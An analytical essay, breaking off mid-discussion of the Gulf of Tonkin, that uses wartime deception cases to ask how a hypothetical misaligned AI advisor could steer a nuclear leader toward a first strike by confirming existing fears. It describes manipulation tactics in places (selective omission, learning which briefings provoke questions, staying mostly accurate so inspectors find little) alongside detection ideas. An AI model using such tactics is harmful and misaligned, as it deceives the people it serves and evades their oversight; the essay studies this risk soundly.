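# Confirming a leader's fears: how far wartime deception is a guide to a misaligned AI advisor

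## The wartime deceiver and the AI advisor: what is being compared

Military deception means misleading an enemy's decision makers so that they act in ways that help the deceiver. Planners and scholars of deception agree most strongly that a deceiver does best by telling the target what the target already thinks. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, reviewed the psychology behind this and concluded that deceptions built on the target's preconceptions seldom fail. This report uses "expectation-confirming deception" to mean misleading someone by strengthening a belief they already hold, rather than giving them a new one.

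The question is whether the finding also holds for a misaligned AI advisor. Suppose the leader of a nuclear-armed state already suspects that a rival is preparing a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the leader's nuclear forces before they can fire. Every morning an AI system condenses intelligence reports into a few pages and answers the leader's follow-up questions. Suppose also that training has left the system with a goal nobody intended, and that a war would advance that goal. Without inventing anything, the system could put a photograph of bombers dispersing at the top of the page, leave out a later one of the same bombers returning, and track which items the leader asks about so that the next briefing contains more like them. Would this work better than wartime deception of an enemy, and would anybody notice?

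The fear can arise without a deceiver. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe analysts who worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

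### Magruder's principle

The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, the opening of a manual on battlefield deception, lists ten maxims for planners. The most relevant here is Magruder's principle, that it is generally easier to get an enemy to keep an existing belief than to change it with invented evidence.

Heuer's explanation is that people fit new information into the picture they already have, especially when the information is ambiguous, as intelligence about an enemy nearly always is. Intelligence also arrives in small pieces, none of them enough to force a rethink. The effect is strong enough to survive a deceiver's own blunders. British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, to make its other turned agents look more genuine, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

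The name comes from John Bankhead Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In April 1862 he held the lower Virginia Peninsula against George McClellan's Union army. The American National Biography's *John Bankhead Magruder* entry credits him with a bluff that led McClellan to waste a month at Yorktown while another Confederate army moved down to block him. In late June, outside Richmond, Magruder had to bluff again. Robert E. Lee was massing most of his troops north of the Chickahominy River to attack part of the Union army. This left Magruder south of the river with 27,000 men against 69,000, according to History of War's *Battle of Gaines’s Mill, 27 June 1862*. The Confederates there made a great deal of noise, and McClellan did not attack them.

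It is doubtful that Magruder earned the honour. The plan was Lee's, and HistoryNet's account treats the episode as Lee's gamble, with a second division under Benjamin Huger making noise alongside Magruder's. McClellan also had other reasons to hold back. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Seven Days’ Battles*, the arrival of Stonewall Jackson's troops on the Union flank convinced him that his supply line was too exposed, and he ruled out an attack south of the river before the main battle of 27 June began. By that account, the deception on the 27th at most kept him from changing his mind.

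The noise confirmed McClellan's belief, held since 1861, that he was badly outnumbered. He was mostly to blame for that belief himself. According to a blog post on Antietam on the Web (2006), the intelligence historian Edwin Fishel concluded that McClellan made up the enemy totals, partly to allow for units he thought his scouts must have missed. He therefore needed very little deceiving. This fits the maxim well, but it makes the case weak evidence for the power of deception, because McClellan might have sat still without any show. If a frightened leader with an AI advisor went to war, there would be the same doubt about whether the advisor had made the difference.

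### Misaligned, sycophantic or mistaken

Allan Pinkerton, who was on McClellan's own side, reinforced the same belief. Allen, in *Intelligence in the Civil War*, a CIA booklet, recounts how McClellan, a former railroad executive, asked Pinkerton to set up his military intelligence service. Pinkerton ran a detective agency, and McClellan was his friend and former client. The campaign therefore includes both figures being compared. Magruder was an outside deceiver, an enemy who reaches the target only through channels that the target treats as intelligence about an enemy. Pinkerton was an inside advisor, someone whom the leader consults and trusts, and who selects or summarises information for the leader. An AI system can also be an inside advisor.

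Pinkerton's motives are harder to establish. His early reports rested on sensible methods such as counting enemy units, though some of his sources were poor. By the middle of 1862, according to Antietam on the Web, he was padding the estimates to reach the numbers McClellan wanted. The Kirkus review of Fishel's *The Secret War for the Union* mentions a hint that the two men conspired to inflate the figures to justify McClellan's inaction, in which case the person deceived was Abraham Lincoln. Honest error, eagerness to please and deliberate deceit would all have produced much the same estimates.

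An AI advisor raises the same three possibilities. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and as an advisor it would strengthen the leader's fear because a frightened leader's decisions serve those aims. A sycophantic AI tends to agree with the user's stated view and has no aim beyond approval; researchers have measured this tendency in current models. A mistaken advisor has no stake in the leader's opinion, but its errors can still confirm what the leader already believes. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist James Johnson's warning that systems trained on human data absorb the biases of the states that build them. A system that has absorbed a country's suspicions will tend to err in the direction its leader expects.

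One alarming briefing cannot show whether an AI advisor is sycophantic, mistaken or misaligned, but a change in the leader's mood might. Suppose a friendly summit leaves the leader feeling calm. The sycophantic system's briefings become calm too. The mistaken system makes the same errors as before, until somebody corrects its data. The misaligned system keeps producing reasons for alarm, or holds them back until they are likely to work. This test could miss a misaligned system that agrees with the leader on everything irrelevant to its aim, since it would look like an ordinary flatterer. The distinction still matters when weighing evidence, because a sycophantic advisor amplifies whatever the leader already feels or believes, including a false sense of safety. Evidence that AI systems flatter people is therefore not yet evidence that they steer them toward aims of their own.

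### Five features on which the two deceivers differ

How much suspicion a message meets depends on the sender's **position**. Anything from an enemy is suspect, sometimes even when it is true. Early in the Second World War, a lost German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, and the officers aboard failed to burn the plans they were carrying for an attack on Holland and Belgium. The US Army manual uses the case as an example of a real windfall being wasted, because the Belgians thought nobody would be so careless and decided the papers were a plant. An inside advisor does not face that suspicion. Rendall and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that officials who fail to see an AI system's limits will rely too much on its judgement, including in a crisis. However, the leader's own people also have access to an inside advisor. McClellan could not read Magruder's orders, but he could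 have checked Pinkerton's arithmetic at any time.

**Control of channels** is how many of the leader's sources the deceiver can shape. A channel is any separate route by which information arrives, such as an agent network, a satellite, a staff officer or an AI summary. According to the US Army manual, deception gets harder as the target has more channels and, within limits, more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. Heuer writes that people trust a small body of consistent evidence more than a larger body that contains some contradictions, and that they rarely notice what is missing. In one experiment he describes, researchers gave one group a full diagram of the ways a system could fail and another group a diagram with parts left out. Participants with the incomplete diagram, including experts, missed gaps that should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered.

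An advisor that writes summaries can mislead by selective disclosure, choosing which true items to show and which to leave out. According to the army manual, a deceiver can mislead by telling only the truth. But the advisor controls only the summary. The leader may still hear a different view from a defence minister, talk to an ally by telephone or watch television.

**Feedback** is what the deceiver learns about the target's reaction. The Allies had unusually good feedback in 1944 because the British were reading German coded messages. Yet when they threatened Norway as part of the deception around D-Day and saw in the intercepts that German troops were staying there, they wrongly concluded that the threat had worked. According to the US Army manual, Hitler kept the troops there for reasons of his own. An AI advisor would have far more feedback, since it would see every question the leader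 asks and every paragraph the leader sends back, perhaps every day for years. It could still make the same mistake and credit its briefings with a decision that had other causes.

The outside deceiver's plainest advantage is its **power to produce real events**. Before three German warships broke out of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day, until the operators put the interference down to the atmosphere. The operators saw the interference on their own screens, so the deception did not depend on their trusting a report. An advisor that only writes briefings cannot do this, and one look at the raw satellite data may contradict it. It can still produce real events indirectly. If its briefings persuade the leader to put forces on alert, the rival may see this and raise its own alert, which would make the next alarming report true. An AI system with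 control over other software, or over anything the rival can observe, could produce such events more directly.

**The act required of the target** may matter most, and here the wartime record looks least like the AI case. The army manual defines the objective of deception as getting enemy decision makers to take actions that the deceiver can exploit. In practice the action has often been to put troops in the wrong place or, as with McClellan, to do nothing. Sometimes the target did attack. In North Africa the British let the Germans capture a false map that showed bad ground around a ridge and good ground straight towards it. The Germans took the route the British wanted, but they had come to attack anyway.

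Magruder did not have to change McClellan's beliefs at all, whereas an advisor pushing for war needs the leader to order something the leader has so far declined to order. As an invented example, suppose a leader rates the harm from suffering a first strike at 100, from striking first (retaliation included) at 80, and from continued peace at 0. If *p* is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the expected harm is 100 × *p* from waiting and 80 from striking, so striking looks better only when *p* is above 0.8. A leader who puts *p* at 0.2 is frightened but still far from giving the order. To bring *p* up to 0.8, the odds of an attack must rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the new evidence must be sixteen times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not.

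The advisor could also make a first strike more likely by lowering the leader's estimate of the loss it would bring. If the advisor convinces the leader that this loss would be only 30, because the rival could hardly hit back, the threshold falls to 0.3. Evidence less than twice as likely if an attack is coming than if it is not would then be enough to reach it. This is why the worries about AI and hidden submarines matter here.

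### Easier, and easier to catch

How easy a deception is and how detectable it is are separate questions. Deception is easier for the advisor than for the wartime deceiver if, with the same effort and nobody watching for a trick, the leader is more likely to form the intended belief or give the intended order. It is more detectable if somebody is more likely to recognise it in time to stop the order. An advisor's deception could be both easier and more detectable, for example if the advisor fooled its leader with little effort but left a complete record of every item it omitted.

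Evidence on the first question comes from comparing how often deceptions succeed with and without a preconception to exploit, or how far advice moves people when it agrees with them and when it does not. History is a poor sample for this because, as Heuer points out, successful deceptions attract historians and operations without any deception do not. Evidence on the second question has to include false alarms as well as detected deceptions. Heuer argues that analysts tend to see deception that is not there, because a hidden plan explains confusing facts so neatly, and that once they assume one, almost nothing can prove them wrong. His example is the CIA's long trouble over Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector. In a nuclear crisis, a false alarm of this kind could mean rejecting a true warning.

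Catching the deceiver may not undo the damage. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received randomly assigned feedback that they were doing well or badly. Their impressions of their own ability persisted even after the experimenters explained that the feedback had been meaningless. A leader could likewise stay just as afraid after learning that the briefings were slanted and switching the system off.

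Nobody has publicly documented an AI advisor deceiving a national leader by confirming the leader's fears, though a government that found a case might well keep it secret. All the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind lacks something. Wartime deceivers faced real stakes but worked from outside. Officials like Pinkerton held an advisor's position but were human. Experiments allow clean comparisons, but their participants have little at stake, and tests of AI systems use the right kind of machine without a real leader. Heuer had a milder version of this problem. Most of his evidence came from the laboratory, so he discussed the findings with experienced intelligence analysts, who broadly agreed that they recognised the processes in their own work. He also conceded how hard it is to show that any particular historical misjudgement came mainly from the biases he described.

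## What the wartime cases and counts show, and under what conditions

Fortitude, the Allied deception plan for the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, is the best-known success for Magruder's principle. In Fortitude South, the Allies tried to convince the Germans that Normandy was the prelude to a much larger landing at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. In Fortitude North, they pretended to threaten Norway. London believed that both had worked, but probably only Fortitude South did.

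### Holding an army at Calais

The Allies knew what Hitler expected because they were reading intercepted messages. British codebreakers were reading German military signals, a source the Allies called Ultra. The Americans were reading the messages of Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo. In late May 1944 Hitler told Oshima that he expected preliminary landings in several places, including Normandy, and then the main assault across the Strait of Dover. This was nearly the story the Allies wanted him to believe. When troops landed in Normandy, he already expected landings there to be secondary.

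The Allies also controlled much of what Germany could learn about southern England. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, describe simulated troop concentrations in the south-east, backed up by agents' reports, rumours and bombing. The Allies could rely fairly safely on the agents' reports, because British intelligence had caught Germany's spies in Britain and was running the useful ones as double agents. But the Allies could not control what German officers saw in Normandy, including how large the supposed diversion was becoming.

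For the plan to work, Hitler only had to leave the divisions already around Calais in place while the Allies built up their beachhead. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landing to repel an invasion that the Allies did not intend to launch.

Even so, Hitler was never completely convinced. He and most of his generals kept considering other landing sites, and they spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg, most heavily at Calais. Daniel and colleagues place deceptions on a scale from those that increase ambiguity, by leaving the target unsure what to believe, to those that mislead, by making one wrong alternative look attractive. They put Fortitude South, just before D-Day, about three quarters of the way toward the misleading end. They expect pure examples of misleading to be rare, because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility.

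Partial belief was enough at Calais, because even a doubtful Hitler would leave some troops there. In *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in twentieth-century wars, Whaley (1969) thought the ideal was to make the enemy certain and wrong. But he advised planners to add a spare false alternative, so that an enemy who ignored the main deception would still be unsure where to look. An advisor pushing for a first strike has no such fallback, because a leader who is unsure whether the rival is about to attack will probably wait.

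Fortitude South also had a time limit. Events eventually expose almost all deceptions, as Daniel and colleagues point out, so a lie only needs to last long enough to be useful. A warning that the main landing is still to come gets weaker each week that the landing does not happen. An advisor's warnings of an imminent first strike would lose credibility in the same way. Vaguer warnings of an attack some day would stay believable for longer, but they give the leader no reason to strike now. This time limit offers some protection in calm times, but probably little in a crisis, because a leader can order a launch within minutes and the lie has to last only until then.

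### What London got wrong about Norway

According to the army manual's maxim on feedback, accurate information about the target's reactions improves a deceiver's chances. Fortitude North shows the limits of that maxim. The Allies created false radio traffic for an army supposedly preparing to cross from Scotland, and London wrongly credited this threat with keeping German troops in Norway. The German radio units never heard the traffic, and the troops stayed for Hitler's own reasons.

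Whaley's table of German divisions by region supports this. Germany had 13 divisions in Norway and Denmark in June 1941, three years before the deception, 16 in January 1944 and 18 on D-Day. Even if the false threat had persuaded Hitler to send all the added divisions, most of the garrison would have been there anyway.

The same doubt applies to the Balkans, where Germany had 28 divisions on D-Day and the Allies had none. Including those in Norway and Denmark, 46 of Germany's 296 divisions, or about 16%, were guarding regions where the Allies had no army. Whaley, who finished his research shortly before the British and American governments began opening their wartime deception files, wondered whether the British had deliberately fed Hitler's fear of a Balkan invasion. He found direct evidence of this only for 1943, when the cover plan for the invasion of Sicily included a feint against Greece.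 Daniel and colleagues, writing after many of the files had opened, list the eastern Mediterranean among the false threats of Plan Bodyguard, the wider scheme that included Fortitude. They credit those threats with helping to hold German forces in both the Balkans and Norway. For Norway, they may be repeating London's mistake. In the Balkans, the Germans were also fighting partisans and holding territory they had taken over from the Italians after Italy surrendered in 1943.

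London could learn from the intercepts that the troops had stayed, but not what Hitler would have done without the deception. It also had only one garrison and one spring to observe. An AI advisor could partly get round this problem by putting an alarming item at the top of some briefings and leaving similar items out of others. After a few months it might have a good idea of what makes the leader ask questions or issue orders. But it could not experiment in this way on the decision it cared about most, a first strike, because leaders order them too rarely. It would have to extrapolate from smaller decisions.

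An AI advisor would also know more than a wartime planner about what the target had seen. According to *An Analysis of Trust in Deception Operations* (Fix, 2009), a planner never has the same picture as the target and never knows exactly which information the target will accept, refuse or miss. An advisor that writes the leader's daily briefing knows the wording of that briefing, but not what the leader heard elsewhere.

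### Trusted sources and Jones's Lemma

The story of the German agent whom the British tried and failed to discredit comes from the memoir of J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee in charge of Britain's double agents. The case matters because a double agent is the closest a wartime deceiver comes to having an inside position. German intelligence officers had recruited this man themselves, so they did not treat his reports like announcements from the enemy.

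Heuer gives several reasons why such trust is hard to shake. Once an analyst has put a judgement in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have an interest in defending it. An officer who hears that his agent is under enemy control can argue that the agent's reports were true anyway, or doubt the accuser. A government that had chosen an AI advisor, tested it and defended its cost would have similar reasons to explain away bad signs. This is only an analogy, and it is based on a single agent, whom Heuer chose as perhaps the most extreme of many examples.

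The army manual's maxim that extra channels make deception harder is called Jones's Lemma, after R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British air force during the war. Each extra channel is another thing to fake, and the target can compare the fakes with one another. A hoaxer on the telephone, for example, has to fake only a voice, while one at the door must also get the face, clothes and paperwork right.

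The lemma matters less when the deceiver is confirming what the target already believes. Heuer argues that a target will usually explain away whatever conflicts with the belief, and that this normally outweighs the harm done to the deception by leaks and by channels the deceiver does not control. The deceiver's own mistakes also matter less. A target may miss half of the planted clues, or give weight to something the deceiver thought trivial. Such errors can ruin an attempt to change the target's mind, but there is a large margin for them when the aim is only to reinforce a belief. A frightened leader who also hears from a defence minister, an ally on the telephone and television news would therefore be less safe than the lemma alone suggests.

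A deceiver can also let evidence reach the target and supply a false explanation for it. In 1941 the Germans could not hide the army they were assembling on the Soviet border. According to Daniel and colleagues, they made it look like an exercise linked to the planned invasion of Britain. They had to plant this explanation from outside and hope it reached Stalin, whereas an AI advisor would explain what satellites and patrols had seen as part of its ordinary work.

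A deceiver who controls a channel still cannot lie through it freely. Whaley notes that the BBC would not have risked its reputation for accurate news by inserting more than very occasional false items, and that a wise deception planner would not have wanted it to. Joseph Goebbels briefly lent the German press and radio to a major deception in 1941, and again in 1942. A misaligned advisor would have the same reason to be accurate nearly all the time. That accuracy would make its rare inaccurate briefings more persuasive, and would leave very few of them for an inspector to find.

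### What the counts can bear

Cases like Fortitude are famous because they worked. To get beyond famous cases, Whaley tried to find every strategic surprise or strategic deception that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle between 1914 and 1968, and he found 68 in sixteen wars. Heuer reports from this research that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and that 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. Whaley's own totals give a slightly lower success rate of 88%, since 57 of the 68 cases involved deception and 50 of those 57 produced surprise.

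In April 1980 the CIA's deception research programme analysed a larger set of Whaley's data, covering 232 engagements. These included 131 deceptions, and in 110 of them the deceiver had built on something the target already believed. Surprise followed in 106 of those 110 (96%) and in 17 of the other 21 (81%).

The two sets of figures differ mainly because they cover different battles. Whaley thought his list of 68 strategic cases was almost complete, so a set of 232 must include many smaller engagements. Both sets show a similar share of deceptions using a preconception (79% and 84%), although Heuer's wording leaves it unclear whether the 79% is a share of all 68 cases or only of those with deception. The 1980 figures are more useful for testing Magruder's principle because they include a comparison group, while a 91% success rate for all deceptions together cannot show whether preconceptions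 helped.

Taken at face value, the 1980 figures support the principle, since deceptions that did not use a preconception failed about five times as often as those that did. But each group had only four failures. If the two groups had been equally likely to fail, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Two more successes among the 21 deceptions that did not use a preconception would have raised their success rate from 81% to 90%. These deceptions still surprised the enemy in 17 of the 21 cases, perhaps because deceivers tried them only when they expected to succeed.

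Whaley's way of finding cases is a bigger problem. In the 2007 reprint of his book, he recalls that only six cases came to him already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he adopted a rule of looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was a sensible way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it would uncover successful ones far more often. When a deception failed and the enemy was ready, there would have been no report of surprise to prompt him to look.

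Judging whether a deception used a preconception has a similar weakness. Anyone who is surprised was expecting something else, or nothing at all, so a researcher who knows how the battle ended can nearly always find a mistaken expectation and say the deceiver exploited it.

The counts also cannot show how much deception adds. Whaley's 68 cases all involve surprise, deception or both, so the 11 without deception are surprises by definition. He did collect 53 battles with neither, but as examples, and his selection does not allow a fair comparison.

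Whaley defined surprise as a sudden military action that its victim had not predicted. This is the most serious limit on applying his results to an AI advisor, because his definition has the deceiver attacking, and a target who attacks first out of fear does not appear as an outcome. The 96% is therefore a measure of how often victims were caught off guard, not the chance that a frightened leader would order a strike.

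### Fears and comforts

Some preconceptions are frightening and others are reassuring, and the counts put them together. Sorting the best-known cases by hand gives a clearer picture.

| Target | What the target already believed | Fear or comfort | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClellan, 1862 | The Confederates outnumber him | Fear | Held back |
| Britain, from 1940 | Germany is going to invade | Fear | Went on expecting an invasion that Hitler had called off |
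| Stalin, 1941 | Germany will not attack without an ultimatum | Comfort | Was overwhelmingly surprised |
| United States, 1941 | Japan wants to avoid war with a stronger power | Comfort | Was unready at Pearl Harbor |
| Germany, 1943 | The Allies may land in Greece | Fear | Reinforced the Balkans |
| Germany, 1944 (Norway) | The Allies may land in Norway | Fear | Kept its garrison, for reasons of its own |
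| Germany, 1944 (Calais) | The main landing will be at Calais | Fear about Calais, comfort about Normandy | Kept divisions near Calais |
| Israel, 1973 | The Arab states will not attack without more air power | Comfort | Was surprised |

The 1943 entry covers the false threats before the invasion of Sicily, including Mincemeat, in which the British planted forged papers on a corpse for the Germans to find. The table has several entries for fears and several for comforting beliefs, so Magruder's principle seems to apply to both. Targets who were comforted left themselves open to attack, while those who were frightened dug in, spread out their forces or kept troops at home. None of the frightened targets attacked because of the fear the deceiver was encouraging.

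This is because most of the deceivers wanted the enemy to stay put, so they chose fears that would have that effect. Nearly all the frightened targets were also already at war, so they did not have to decide whether to start one. The table therefore shows only that these deceivers seldom wanted fear to lead to an attack, not that it cannot.

The British case suggests that experience in deceiving others does not protect against being deceived. Britain was running elaborate deceptions of its own, yet according to Whaley it accepted a flimsy German campaign to keep the invasion threat alive for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled the plan. Whaley concluded more generally that deceivers almost always succeeded, however skilled their victims were at deception. His method of finding cases probably exaggerates their success rate, but the British example is hard to dismiss.

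An episode from 1967 is closer to the AI case than anything in the table. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt, its ally, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. This was false, and historians still disagree about whether Moscow was lying or mistaken. Within days, Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria to check and found no sign of the troops. By then President Nasser was moving his army into the Sinai desert, next to Israel, and he did not turn back. On 5 June Israel attacked. The false warning came from a source Nasser trusted and confirmed a fear he already had. His response helped bring on the war, although Egypt did not fire first. Whaley lists the war among his 68 cases, but as a surprise achieved by Israel, so his count does not capture the effect of the false warning.

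Governments do not always act on alarm from a trusted source. In November 1977 President Sadat of Egypt announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Heuer notes that Israeli military intelligence judged this most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, a natural suspicion after the 1973 war. The Israeli government received Sadat anyway, and the visit led to peace.

According to Heuer, staff in offices that watch for attacks tend to overestimate the likelihood of an attack because they have trained on the warning signs and rehearsed the scenario. This makes it very hard to persuade them that nothing is happening, and it should make it easier to persuade them that something is. But a deceiver can weaken this tendency. Heuer describes the old trick of provoking several false alerts so that staff discount the real one. An advisor that raised the alarm too often would likewise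 lead staff to discount its warnings.

### Which of the five differences the record covers

The wartime record is most useful on control of channels and on feedback, because deceivers worked hard at both and historians can now read their files. It is much less useful on the advisor's position, because apart from double agents and Moscow's warning to Cairo, the deceivers in these cases were enemies whom the target had good reason to distrust.

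The wartime successes may be a misleading guide to an advisor that cannot produce real events. Fortitude had real bombers and armies behind it, and the Germans had real troops on the Soviet border to explain away. Nearly every deceiver in Whaley's list could move forces as well as make false claims, so we cannot tell from the success rates how well words alone would have worked. An advisor that could only write briefings might do much worse.

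The wartime record offers the least evidence about the act required of the leader, because the Egyptian case is the only one in which a leader took a step toward war that he might not otherwise have taken, and nobody knows whether anyone intended him to.

In every case Whaley studied, security was imperfect and the victim received some more or less specific warning, but was usually surprised anyway. Victims sometimes had the enemy's real plans and took them for fakes. This suggests that deception is hard to detect, but these victims were observing a hostile headquarters from outside. They could not order the deceiver to hand over its drafts, compare what it had received with what it had passed on, or ask it the same question twice under different conditions. A government that thought to do so could do all of this with its own advisor.

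## Officials who fed leaders their own fears from inside government

A government can also question its own intelligence service and order it to hand over everything it has collected. The leaders in the next three cases had that power, yet their officials still told them mainly what fitted a fear they already held. The officials worked for the Soviet KGB in the early 1980s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1964, and the American agencies that wrote the president's morning briefing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their position was much closer to an AI advisor's than Magruder's was.

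### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The search was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB residencies, the service's offices in foreign capitals, had to collect the signs. Andropov became leader of the Soviet Union in November 1982 and then received the results of the search he had ordered.

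According to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the operation. After that attack, Soviet leaders had good reason to prefer a false alarm to another surprise.

Many of the signs the KGB looked for could not have shown whether the West was planning a nuclear attack. In February 1983, according to E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?*, KGB headquarters asked residencies to report increases in the price of blood for transfusions, unusual numbers of lights and cars at government buildings, and information from clergymen and bankers who supposedly knew of the plot. But British blood donors are not paid, defence officials sometimes work late in peacetime, and clergymen have no role in nuclear policy.

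One weak sign should hardly change anyone's mind, but many weak signs can if the person reading them counts each as separate evidence. The invented leader in the first section needed evidence sixteen times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If a lit ministry window is only 1.15 times as likely when an attack is coming, twenty signs of that strength, multiplied together as if they were independent, give 1.15²⁰, or about 16. But one busy week at the ministry might explain all twenty, and then together they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

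Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that some of his colleagues did not believe the West was planning a first strike but reported alarming signs because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters treated the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more. The officers learned what Moscow wanted to hear about from its next set of instructions. The writer Ben Macintyre similarly says in CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* that Andropov's officers found evidence because he was certain they would.

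The Soviets apparently used a computer model as well. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents abroad. It estimated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power. If an officer in London reported a sign that he privately thought worthless, the model would have received the report but not his doubts. It is unclear how much the leadership relied on these results. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, warned that Soviet plans for computers tended not to be carried out.

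The most dangerous moment came in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some NATO aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended nearly all other flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Soviet helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would have fired them.

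These details come from a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, completed in 1990. The board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". American intelligence agencies had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, a judgement the board called overconfident.

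Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was. Simon Miles, who worked from Warsaw Pact archives, argues that RYAN was far from operational in November 1983 and that the Soviet bloc's observers watched the exercise fairly calmly. *A Cold War Conundrum* treats the scare as real, but also finds that the Kremlin exploited it at home and made ordinary people more afraid. The board has stronger evidence of what Soviet forces did than of what Andropov believed, because a cautious army may prepare for the worst during an enemy exercise even if its leaders do not expect war. There is also no clear evidence that the residencies' reports caused the military moves, and Soviet forces could observe the exercise themselves. RYAN is therefore good evidence that insiders will pass on a fear they do not share, but much weaker evidence that doing so can bring a nuclear state close to launching.

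There are several explanations for why the scare did not end in nuclear use, and the board gave much of the credit to Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. He saw that parts of the Soviet forces had gone to an unusual level of alert and decided not to raise the alert of Western forces in response. Nobody had told him what the Soviet moves might mean, and the board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A matching alert would have given Moscow a stronger sign of attack than lit windows.

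The exercise also ended on 11 November without an attack, which made the fear harder to sustain. Meanwhile, Soviet reconnaissance aircraft were probably checking whether American naval forces were moving forward. The residencies had no control over what the pilots saw, and seeing no such movement would have been reassuring. If Miles is right, nobody in Moscow was close to ordering a strike anyway.

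The same kind of bureaucracy can leave a leader too calm as easily as too frightened. In Washington, officials were confirming a comforting belief. Analysts knew that the United States was not going to start a war, and assumed that the Kremlin knew it too. When the British passed on warnings about the Soviet reaction, some Americans suspected London of trying to make President Reagan tone down his rhetoric, and the State Department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical account to discourage them. According to the board, no edition of the president's daily intelligence briefing mentioned Able Archer or the Soviet response during the exercise. Reagan learned more in June 1984 from a memorandum by the CIA's director, and described the events as "really scary".

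The distortion came to light because Gordievsky was passing secrets to the British. British intelligence at first wondered whether RYAN was a bluff to make the West scale back its military build-up. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later used the scare to try to influence Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. The British and American governments thus learned that the reports were slanted, but the leaders in Moscow who received them did not. The public could not read the board's review until 2015.

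### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two nights later the crews of the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, mistakenly thought they were under attack again. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds at supposed boats, and the crews counted over two dozen torpedoes. The radar echoes were false, and the torpedo sounds came from the ships' own violent turns.

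President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that same day. He then used the incident to persuade Congress to pass a resolution allowing him to use force in Southeast Asia. He had reason to believe the attack had happened, since the first one had been real. He also had reasons to want to believe it, because his officials had drafted a resolution of this kind in June and he needed to avoid looking weak beside his hawkish opponent, Barry Goldwater, in the middle of an election campaign.

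The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, had supplied the first warning. Robert Hanyok reconstructs how it went wrong in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified study he wrote as an NSA historian. A US Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted part of an order telling three boats to prepare for "military operations". The order did not name a target. The Marines added their own interpretation, that the boats were going to attack the American patrol. The patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, mistook this for part of the North Vietnamese order. A US Navy listening post in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling.

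At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August were being taken under tow. The warning had included one of them. Instead of withdrawing the warning, the NSA suggested in a later report that other boats, from a base to the south, had carried out the attack. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour to get there in time, about 58% faster than their top speed.

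By early afternoon in Washington, Johnson had approved the strikes, but Herrick was reporting doubts. Pilots overhead had seen the destroyers' wakes and no other vessels. Then the NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report shooting down two planes and having "sacrificed two ships". The NSA had apparently combined two separate messages, the first probably about the fighting on 2 August. The navy post's version of that message had "two comrades" rather than two ships. Hanyok estimated that the message was drafted at about the time the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on the battle.

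Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and the military chiefs concluded that afternoon, from five pieces of evidence, that an attack had taken place. Two of them, the planes and the ships, came from this translation. A third was the judgement of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, that the attack was real. According to *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006), Sharp had been doubtful until he saw the same translation, which he told a colleague "pins it down better than anything so far". So three of the five depended on one faulty document, and the other two were sailors' reports of lights.

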